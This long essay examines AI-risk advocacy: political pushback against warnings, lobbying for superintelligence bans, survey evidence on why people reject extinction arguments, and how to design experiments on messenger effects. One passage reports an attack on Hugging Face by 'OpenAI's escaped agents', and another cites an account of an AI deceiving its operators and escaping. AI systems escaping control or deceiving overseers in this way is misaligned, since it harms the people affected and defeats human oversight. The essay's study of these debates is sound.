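In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

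Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rebutted the accusation.

Sacks claimed that Anthropic exaggerates the danger for profit and that state rules burden small companies. These claims need different answers, because the first bears only on how far to trust Anthropic's testimony, while the second is an objection to the rules themselves. His statement is poor evidence that Anthropic's image turned him against regulation, since someone who already thought the rules were harmful would also have good reason to attack their best-known supporter.

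The episode also suggests that respectability offers limited protection from criticism. Anthropic's money, expertise and access to officials made it easier for Sacks to portray its warnings as a business strategy. Critics would find it hard to accuse a hunger striker of commercial motives, though they could easily dismiss him as a crank.

Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson also complained of "fearmongering" in response to an essay by Amodei. Officials of rival governments can use the same word because it lets them dismiss a warning without saying which part is false.

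Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, once declared himself "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and called for regulation. A year later, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that he was unconvinced Congress needed to crack down on them. He explained that being scared was not enough to legislate on, because he would "need to know what is the threat or the harm" that a law was meant to stop. Dressing better or speaking more calmly would not have met that objection, because campaigners needed to identify a specific danger and a law that would reduce it.

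### Inside or outside?

Lieu's change of mind shows how easily persuasion inside institutions can be reversed. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath describe one advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Industry lobbyists could also hold meetings, and Politico reported that after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous.

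In Britain, the AI industry's advantage over campaigners in access to policymakers is greatest with ministers, who have the most power. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. ControlAI mainly briefs backbench MPs and members of the House of Lords, who can start a debate but can't usually pass a law against the government's wishes.

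ControlAI's supporters have started debates on superintelligence, including two in the House of Lords. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. In September, he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In October, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

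Burnham's language changed on 30 November, when he told MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. He may have been responding to his own scientists rather than to campaigners, or months of pressure from MPs may have made him more willing to act on the letter. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, so the two influences are hard to separate.

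The outside route tries to give politicians a reason to act even if no advocate has charmed them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). When they proposed it, Sanders urged candidates to "start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). If voters choose between candidates on this issue, lobbyists will find it harder to talk the winners out of a ban. The danger is that a ban promoted by progressives becomes a party cause.

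Events may put more outside pressure on policymakers than marches or candidates do. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes how Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, demanded answers to 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. The attack gave Hawley and Sanders, who agree on little, the same reason to be alarmed. It was also the kind of specific example of harm that Lieu had asked for.

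British campaigns on other issues show both routes succeeding and failing. The Conservative Environment Network, founded by party insiders, built a group of more than 130 MPs, which shrank to 49 after the 2024 election. Greenpeace worked from outside the parties and collected 223,737 voters' pledges on the climate, but its supporters sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates. Friends of the Earth combined both routes in its Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Most voters and politicians already accepted that climate change was real, so AI campaigners shouldn't expect to succeed as quickly.

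### Does outside pressure help the insiders?

Politicians may be more willing to meet a formally dressed adviser when voters have been writing to them or marching. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their party, so a protest could influence policy by securing a meeting. A radical flank effect could also help the adviser or lead politicians to avoid the whole movement.

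ControlAI already uses both approaches, and says its online tools have helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. But lgonza estimates that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to only five to ten signatures. Politicians may discount messages that take a minute to send. The emails may still have made MPs more likely to accept a briefing, which an estimate of direct signatures would miss.

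There is little sign so far that the movement's worst incidents have ruined its lobbyists' relations with policymakers. The 70 or more British lawmakers signed their letter five months after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. But the attack happened in California, and lawmakers in London may never have connected it with ControlAI. An attack in Britain by someone linked to a British group would test those relations much more severely.

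ControlAI could test whether polite pressure helps by asking constituents of a randomly chosen half of the 650 MPs to email them before it invites all the MPs to a briefing. If 20% of MPs normally accept an invitation and the emails raise that to 30%, the experiment would have a more than 80% chance of detecting the difference. It might understate the effect, because an MP persuaded by the emails could recruit a friend from the other group.

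Researchers can't assign real blockades at random, but they could adapt the Belgian experiment by showing politicians a news report about an AI blockade, a peaceful AI march or no protest, and then asking whether they would meet a separate, moderate group. An actual invitation from that group would be a better test than a question, since agreeing to a meeting takes a politician's time and perhaps risks some reputation. If those who had seen the blockade report accepted less often, that would directly support Leicht's fear that protesters damage respectable organisations. If they accepted more often, that would suggest blockades help moderate groups get meetings.

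## What reasons do people give for rejecting AI risk arguments?

People who reject warnings that AI could cause human extinction mostly cite reasons about AI itself or problems they consider more urgent, and rarely mention the people giving the warnings. They may not know their own motives, but their explanations are the obvious place to look for substantive objections.

### What the public says

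In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, while 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to another 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the main themes in the explanations from the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could fall under several themes.

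| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is too limited to worry about now |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or consciousness to be dangerous |
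| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

None of these themes is about the messenger. The closest is science fiction, which about ten people mentioned. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies." A few of the answers about AI's benefits also objected to "doom and gloom", which is partly a complaint about tone. However, the respondents read a sentence on a screen and didn't see a speaker or get delayed by a blockade, so a survey about a protest might produce more complaints about the protesters.

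The statement's wording probably made "other priorities" a more common reason, since many people rejected its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But people also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war could still want strict safety tests. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half.

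Many of those who said "not yet" treated AI's limits in 2023 as reason enough not to worry. One pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a dictated text message. Campaigners could reply that safeguards take years to prepare or that AI has since become more capable, and neither reply depends much on who gives it.

The 23.4% covers only people who disagreed with the statement and happened to give that reason. David Moss, who wrote the analysis, explained this to a reader who took the figure to mean that only 23% of people doubt that AI could cause extinction. In the organisation's earlier survey, 13% of Americans put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and about 30% put it between zero and 4%. Some of these people presumably agreed with the statement anyway, since a person can want governments to work on a danger she thinks is remote.

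No newer survey appears to have asked a large group of people who reject the extinction claim to explain why. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025) included a similar question, which asked people who rated AI's risks to society as low for their main reason. Only 6% of Americans gave that rating, which was too few to analyse. Among the 57% who rated the risks as high, 27% were mainly worried that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, and 17% mentioned the difficulty of controlling it. Many people who are unmoved by extinction warnings are therefore probably worried about AI for other reasons.

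Even voters who think extinction is likely often have other priorities. In the June 2026 poll, few of them put AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain suggested in The Argument (2026) that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI's effects in their own lives. If he is right, events could do more to weaken this objection than any change in how campaigners present themselves.

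### What AI researchers say

Researchers who build AI systems reject the warnings for some of the same reasons, and critics can't easily accuse them of not understanding the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field took the most common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts and asked participants whether they agreed:

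- 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks.
- 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about.
- 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.
- 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

These figures are much higher than those for similar themes among the public, partly because agreeing with an objection is easier than thinking of one.

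In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 20% must therefore have believed both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should worry about them. This group objected only to how large the risks are said to be, so a campaigner would be mistaken to treat them as opponents.

Participants who saw future AI as a tool were more likely to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. Rebutting the off-switch objection may therefore do little to persuade someone who still thinks of AI as ordinary software.

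Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

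That evidence is thin. Only about 25 participants were familiar with scalable oversight, and some of them were probably the survey's few safety researchers, nearly all of whom rejected the claim about off switches. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their views barely changed, whether it was a warning from a famous researcher or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether education would help, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main problem.

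For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024, asking 4,260 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) were each named more often than existential risk.

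O'Donovan and colleagues see the finding that only 3% of researchers put extinction first as a corrective to the AI safety movement's focus on speculative dangers. However, the finding doesn't show that the other 97% reject the argument for extinction risk. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance and was certain that misinformation would get worse could reasonably have put misinformation first.

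Asking researchers for a probability gives a very different impression. Field reports that roughly 40% of researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave a catastrophic outcome a more than 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as if they could predict the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The first objection would apply whoever ran the survey. The second is a reason to check the questions for bias, but it isn't enough to conclude that they are biased.

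### Arguments about AI and arguments about people

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed eight years of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and writers on the Lex Fridman podcast to find out where the two sides of the AI risk debate disagree. It used three language models to break down guests' statements about AI's effects into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and the premises behind it. A premise could be a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

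The interviews contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one to find premises that could not both be true. They then identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. Causal claims made up 40% of these root disagreements, forecasts 26%, present facts 19% and values 11%. Present facts were the most common kind of premise, so the two sides discussed them often but disagreed about them relatively little.

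Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage and use well-behaved systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to rewrite themselves, and argues that an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Koçak and colleagues trace this dispute to a few questions, such as whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun came to admire Yampolskiy, that would not necessarily bring either of them closer to an answer.

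Koçak and colleagues also list every causal argument they found. The most common optimistic argument, that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon, appeared in ten chains. The argument that the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own appeared in eight. The argument that AI has no motive to dominate anyone, because it lacks the drives that evolution gave humans, appeared in six. All three dispute the premises of AI risk arguments.

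A few guests instead tried to dismiss the warning by explaining why people believe it. One argued that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around, and that their talk of extinction reflects anxiety about losing that status. In two chains of reasoning, guests attributed the fear to culture, including a century of stories about robots taking over. Another guest compared belief in AI doom to a new religion. These are four of the 101 entries on the optimistic side of the list.

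These explanations are ad hominem and don't address the arguments that AI is dangerous. The comparison with religion is partly an exception, because the guest also objected to the argument itself, complaining that believers invent a mechanism when someone asks how AI would kill everyone.

In six of the 115 entries on their side, pessimists similarly attribute their opponents' inadequate caution to complacency, self-censorship or motivated reasoning.

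Critics can't be sorted into those who have arguments and those who only attack people, because the same person can do both. On the podcast, Marc Andreessen argued that claims about AI doom are untestable, and contradictory because the machine is supposed to be brilliant enough to destroy the world but can be derailed by a bug. These are substantive objections, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how an AI could deceive its operators and escape through security flaws at least partly answers them. But Andreessen has also called the movement a cult.

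*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs three common objections without attributing them to anyone. It treats the identity of their proponents as having little or no relevance. This approach works well for judging arguments, but it can't explain why a particular listener accepts one.

People may explain warnings away more often than the podcast interviews indicate. Koçak and colleagues told the models to summarise guests' views on AI's risks and effects, so the models may have left out remarks about campaigners. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they compared the chains with the models' summaries rather than with the original interviews. People who agree to a three-hour interview also probably argue more carefully than people who post a one-line reply online.

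### What happens when people read the arguments

If people respond to the substance of a message, different arguments should change their verdict even when no speaker is visible. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of several short arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

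In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen in about one in 80 polls. In the main poll, which had about 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rose by about 1.3%.

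A speaker's style or image can't explain this reversal, because participants in both polls read text on a screen. The most natural explanation is that participants took the counterarguments seriously. But AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so the two polls may have differed in other ways. The upward shift in the main poll was also small, and chance would produce a shift at least that large more than one time in 20.

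AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy" and did not check carefully for errors. People gave lower estimates when they chose a range than when they used a slider or typed a number. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

As a control, AI Impacts included an argument that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it did little to raise their estimates. Some of them were evidently not judging how well the argument supported its conclusion. The polls therefore provide some evidence that content matters, but much less that people can tell a good argument from a bad one.

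An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all. A reader commenting on the post suggested that this was because many participants were already more worried than the experts. The argument said that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, while participants started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Those with higher estimates who trusted the experts would have had good reason to lower them. This is a simpler explanation than the public having stopped trusting experts.

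Counterarguments don't always reduce concern. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard some too, and its average estimate still rose. One difference is that Nate Soares was there to answer them, whereas AI Impacts left its counterarguments unanswered. Testing whether the answers mattered would require an experiment that gives replies to only some readers.

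### Disliking the remedy

Some people may deny a danger because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea on political issues such as climate change and crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which people read a forecast of rising global temperatures and a proposed policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, only 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast. When it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief in the forecast.

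Similarly, liberals who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Each experiment had 120 to 188 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Solution aversion is doubting a danger because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unenforceable, or would give China an advantage, has a substantive objection to the ban. If she concludes that superintelligence must therefore be safe, she has made a mistake, because a remedy's drawbacks have no bearing on the size of the danger. Solution aversion is distinct from a source effect, because the speaker stays the same, and from an objection to the premises.

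The remedy a message proposes can also affect what people think of the speaker. A Republican who reads about global warming alongside a proposal for a carbon tax may guess that a liberal wrote both, and so trust the forecast less. Distrust of the assumed author could therefore explain part of Campbell and Kay's result.

No published experiment appears to have attached different remedies to the same AI extinction warning and measured how many people believed it. Solution aversion could explain one result in Field's survey, though. Participants were asked whether they agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. On a five-point scale, those who wanted to build AI that outperforms humans soon averaged 3.4, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. This correlation can't show whether people who want fast progress persuade themselves that the off switch will work, or whether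 people sincerely trust the off switch and so have good reason to want fast progress.

If solution aversion affects how people receive AI messages, its strength should depend on what the campaigner demands. Most Americans like the idea of safety standards, so a campaigner who asks for them gives few listeners a motive to deny the danger. Demanding a ban or a freeze would give more people that motive, especially those who work in the industry or enjoy its products. When a group that blocks doors also demands a ban, observers may blame the blockade for disbelief that the demand caused.

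## How can a study separate dislike of the messenger from disagreement with the argument?

Interviewing those observers would not show whether the blockade or the demand put them off. People often don't know what changed their minds, so someone who dislikes protesters may sincerely believe she rejected their evidence. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake, blaming "bad optics" when their argument failed on its merits. Researchers have to vary the messenger and the argument independently to separate dislike from disagreement, and they need more participants than many tests of AI messages have had.

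### Why asking people is not enough

A rationalisation is an explanation that someone constructs after making a judgement and sincerely believes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little direct access to how they reach their judgements. When asked to explain a judgement, they work out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

In one study, 52 passers-by chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

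People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed participants an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and answered questions either warmly or coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were much the same in both versions, but most people who saw the cold version found them irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the features irritating. Similarly, a person who objects to a ban on superintelligence may therefore find a campaigner's voice shrill, then say the shrillness put her off.

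In another of their studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them later said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Yet this group's ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise. Similarly, even if many people tell a campaigner that a blockade turned them against the cause, it may have annoyed them without changing their opinion.

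Opinions about a cause can change what people see at a protest. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed all viewers the same video of a demonstration. Half believed the crowd was protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed it was protesting against the American military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy outside a recruitment centre. Viewers who shared a cultural outlook but believed the protest was about different causes disagreed sharply about key facts, such as whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. If an opponent of an AI freeze calls a march threatening, she may have that impression because she disagrees with the marchers.

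People sometimes know their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine features, such as size and kitchen quality, and then to report how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between a person's report and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a similar study about films it was 0.57. People's reports about their own choices were also more accurate than those of observers who had seen all the same choices, so people were not merely guessing from their own behaviour.

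However, these participants were comparing labelled features and had little reason to be embarrassed by any of them. Someone who thinks it unfair to judge speakers by their clothes has a motive not to notice when they do it themselves. The objections that Rethink Priorities collected from people who rejected the extinction statement are therefore good evidence of which reasons people are willing to give, but not of whether a different messenger would have changed their answers.

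Asking people whether an event made them more or less supportive creates a further problem. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) found that people often answer such questions with the opinion they already hold. When protesters disrupted American town hall meetings about health care reform, 35% of people told Gallup that the protests had made them more sympathetic to the protesters' views, and 21% said less. Among Republicans, 51% said more and 8% said less, while among Democrats, 17% said more and 39% said less. This is roughly what you would expect if people were giving their opinion of the reform. The University of Pennsylvania's poll on disruptive climate protest probably has the same weakness.

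Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, and then what they would have thought if they had not known about the event. In their experiments, this method's estimates came closer to the true effect, but it relies on people to guess correctly what they would otherwise have thought.

### A worked example

Researchers who randomly assign messages to participants don't have to rely on anyone's explanation of why a message did or didn't persuade them. Suppose each participant in an experiment reads one of four messages, chosen at random, calling for a pause in AI development. The speaker is either a professor or an activist, and the argument is either strong or weak. Participants then rate their support for the pause from 0 to 100. Researchers call this a 2×2 factorial experiment because it varies two features that each have two versions. The table shows invented average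 ratings for two possible outcomes.

| | Professor | Activist | Points lost by using the activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, strong argument | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Case A, weak argument | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Case B, strong argument | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| Case B, weak argument | 50 | 44 | 6 |

In case A, the activist gets 6 points fewer than the professor whichever argument she makes. But the strong argument beats the weak one by 10 points for both speakers, so people weigh the argument equally whoever delivers it. In case B, the strong argument still beats the weak one by 10 points for the professor but by only 2 for the activist, because people have largely stopped weighing what she says. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Here the interaction is 8 points, the difference between 10 and 2.

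The two cases call for different responses. In case A, an activist with a strong argument (54) does better than a professor with a weak one (50), so a group that can't recruit professors should work on its argument. In case B, improving the activist's argument would gain only 2 points, while giving the strong argument to the professor would gain 14.

A study that used only one argument might not distinguish these cases. If the researchers chose the weak argument, they would find averages of 50 and 44 in both cases.

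Even case B doesn't prove that people dislike the activist. Some participants may have stopped reading when they saw the word "activist", as the elaboration likelihood model might predict. Others may have read everything and discounted the facts they couldn't check, which is reasonable if the strong argument depends on a safety test that only the activist describes. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by basing the argument on a public document that participants can open.

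An American experiment produced something close to case A. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand asked more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters for their opinions on policy issues. As Rand and Tappin explain in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, participants first saw their party leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. Seeing the leader's position moved opinions towards it, but the opposing argument changed opinions by a similar amount whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. The full study, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), used 24 issues and 48 messages, so the result doesn't depend on a single message. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*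 and confirmed its results.

The experiment shows that people can weigh an argument their leader rejects, which is encouraging for campaigners whose opponents include popular politicians. But Trump and Biden didn't deliver the arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether people would weigh an argument from a speaker they dislike.

### How many people would it take?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of participants they need depends on how widely people's answers vary, which the standard deviation measures. On a 0–100 scale, 25 is a plausible value. To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is:

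2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. For a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 9, or about 1,090 people in each group and 2,180 in total.

An interaction is harder to detect than an average penalty for using an activist. Researchers estimate the average penalty by comparing two halves of the sample, but to estimate the interaction they have to combine four averages, each from a quarter of the sample. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman shows that this doubles the margin of error. Halving it again takes four times as many people, so a study needs about 8,720 participants to detect a 3-point interaction, four times as many as for an average penalty of the same size.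 The figure of 16 in the title applies when the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, which Gelman thinks is a reasonable default.

| What the 2×2 experiment needs to detect | Total participants |
|---|---|
| An average penalty of 6 points, as in case A | 545 |
| An average penalty of 3 points | 2,180 |
| An interaction of 8 points, as in case B | 1,225 |
| An interaction of 3 points | 8,720 |
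| An interaction of 1.5 points | 34,900 |

A study just large enough to detect the penalty in case A would miss the interaction in case B more than half the time. Researchers might then report that people dislike activists but still listen to them, when the argument had in fact lost four-fifths of its force. The interaction in case B is fairly easy to detect because this loss is so large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction and recommends sample sizes according to their shape.

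Small studies can also exaggerate the interactions they detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that the interaction estimates that reach significance in such a study will be more than three times too large on average.

Another common mistake is to test the argument's effect separately for each speaker. With 100 people per message, researchers might find that the strong argument adds 10 points for the professor, which is statistically significant, and 6 for the activist, which is not. They might then wrongly conclude that it works only for the professor, even though chance could easily produce the 4-point difference between the two effects.

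Many campaigners work with much smaller samples. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study of 100 people, which found that short explanations could increase concern about AI. If a study of that size split participants equally between two speakers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if that difference were at least about 14 points.

Researchers can use fewer participants if they ask for people's opinions both before and after they read a message, because much of the variation in answers comes from what people already thought. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used this method and calculated that it needed 500 people per group to detect a 3-point difference, less than half of 1,090.

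Answering the first question could affect the answer to the second, for instance if people want to appear consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the evidence usually cited to justify the method comes from six experiments, all with convenience samples. A related worry, that participants guess the purpose of a study and try to help, seems less serious. In studies involving over 12,000 people, described in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants what the experimenters were looking for, and this did not change the results.

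### What a label brings with it

Gallegos and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the messenger. They gave 1,601 Americans identical messages about policies such as paying college athletes, labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or with no author given. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, each policy had only one message, so the experiment could not show whether the label changed how people weighed good and bad arguments. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI's environmental impact had a similar limit, because it paired each messenger with both good and bad news rather than with good and bad arguments.

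Messages without a named author provide a baseline. Without that baseline, researchers who find a gap between the professor and the activist can't tell whether the professor gained support or the activist lost it. But readers make their own guesses about who wrote an anonymous message. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 39% of participants thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Someone who reads an anonymous warning about extinction may likewise picture a scientist or a crank.

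Manipulation checks test whether participants noticed what the researchers varied. In this experiment, 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label. Dropping everyone who fails the check can undo the random assignment. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped 29 people from the AI group and 74 from the human group, the gap between the labels grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points. The people who doubted that a human wrote the message may have been unusually suspicious, and removing them could have made the human group look more persuadable. It is safer to rely on the result for all participants and to report, as a supplement, the result without those who failed the check. Li and Gulotty also recommend taking into account whether the information changed the beliefs it concerned.

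A label can also change beliefs that researchers meant to keep constant. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that people who read that a country is "a democracy" also become more likely to think it is in Europe. Similarly, people who read that a speaker is an activist may assume she wants to ban chatbots or votes for the left. The resulting penalty would look like dislike of activists, but part of it would be disagreement with a demand she never made.

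Researchers can check for this with a placebo test, which asks about something that should be the same in every version, such as what law the speaker wants. If people give different answers for the professor and the activist, the comparison is contaminated. Dafoe and colleagues also tested three ways to prevent the problem:

- Asking participants to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work.
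- Stating the background details did work, but only for those details and others closely related to them.
- Writing a chance event into the story tended to work for all the background beliefs they measured, though it raised other difficulties.

For an AI message, the chance event could be a coin toss that decides whether the professor or the activist presents a statement they wrote together. But readers would then know that a professor endorsed the activist's words, which might remove the penalty the researchers wanted to measure.

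### Real messengers come as a package

Labels have the advantage of being easy to vary one at a time. If a study instead compares videos of a real professor and a real activist, viewers who prefer the professor may be responding to his job, his manner or his demand. Changing several things at once, as Engagious did with its script, is a sensible way to improve a message, but it makes it hard to tell which change helped.

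Researchers could film one actor giving the same speech several times, varying the clothes (a suit or a protest T-shirt) and the manner (calm or angry). Nisbett and Wilson used much the same method when they filmed a teacher acting warm and cold. Every version of the speech would also have to state the same level of danger.

A single pair of speeches might differ in some accidental way. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used a language model to write a slightly different message for each participant while keeping the basic content and tone the same, so the results did not depend on one particular phrase. For AI risk messages, researchers would need to check that the model had not made the activist's version less careful, since it may have picked up common stereotypes about activists.

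Conjoint experiments vary many features at once. Participants repeatedly choose between two profiles whose features are set at random. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test climate messages in Britain. Each participant compared four pairs of messages, which varied in whether they opened positively or negatively, which benefits they mentioned and which policies they proposed. A similar experiment on AI risk messages could vary the speaker's job, politics, tactics, tone and demand.

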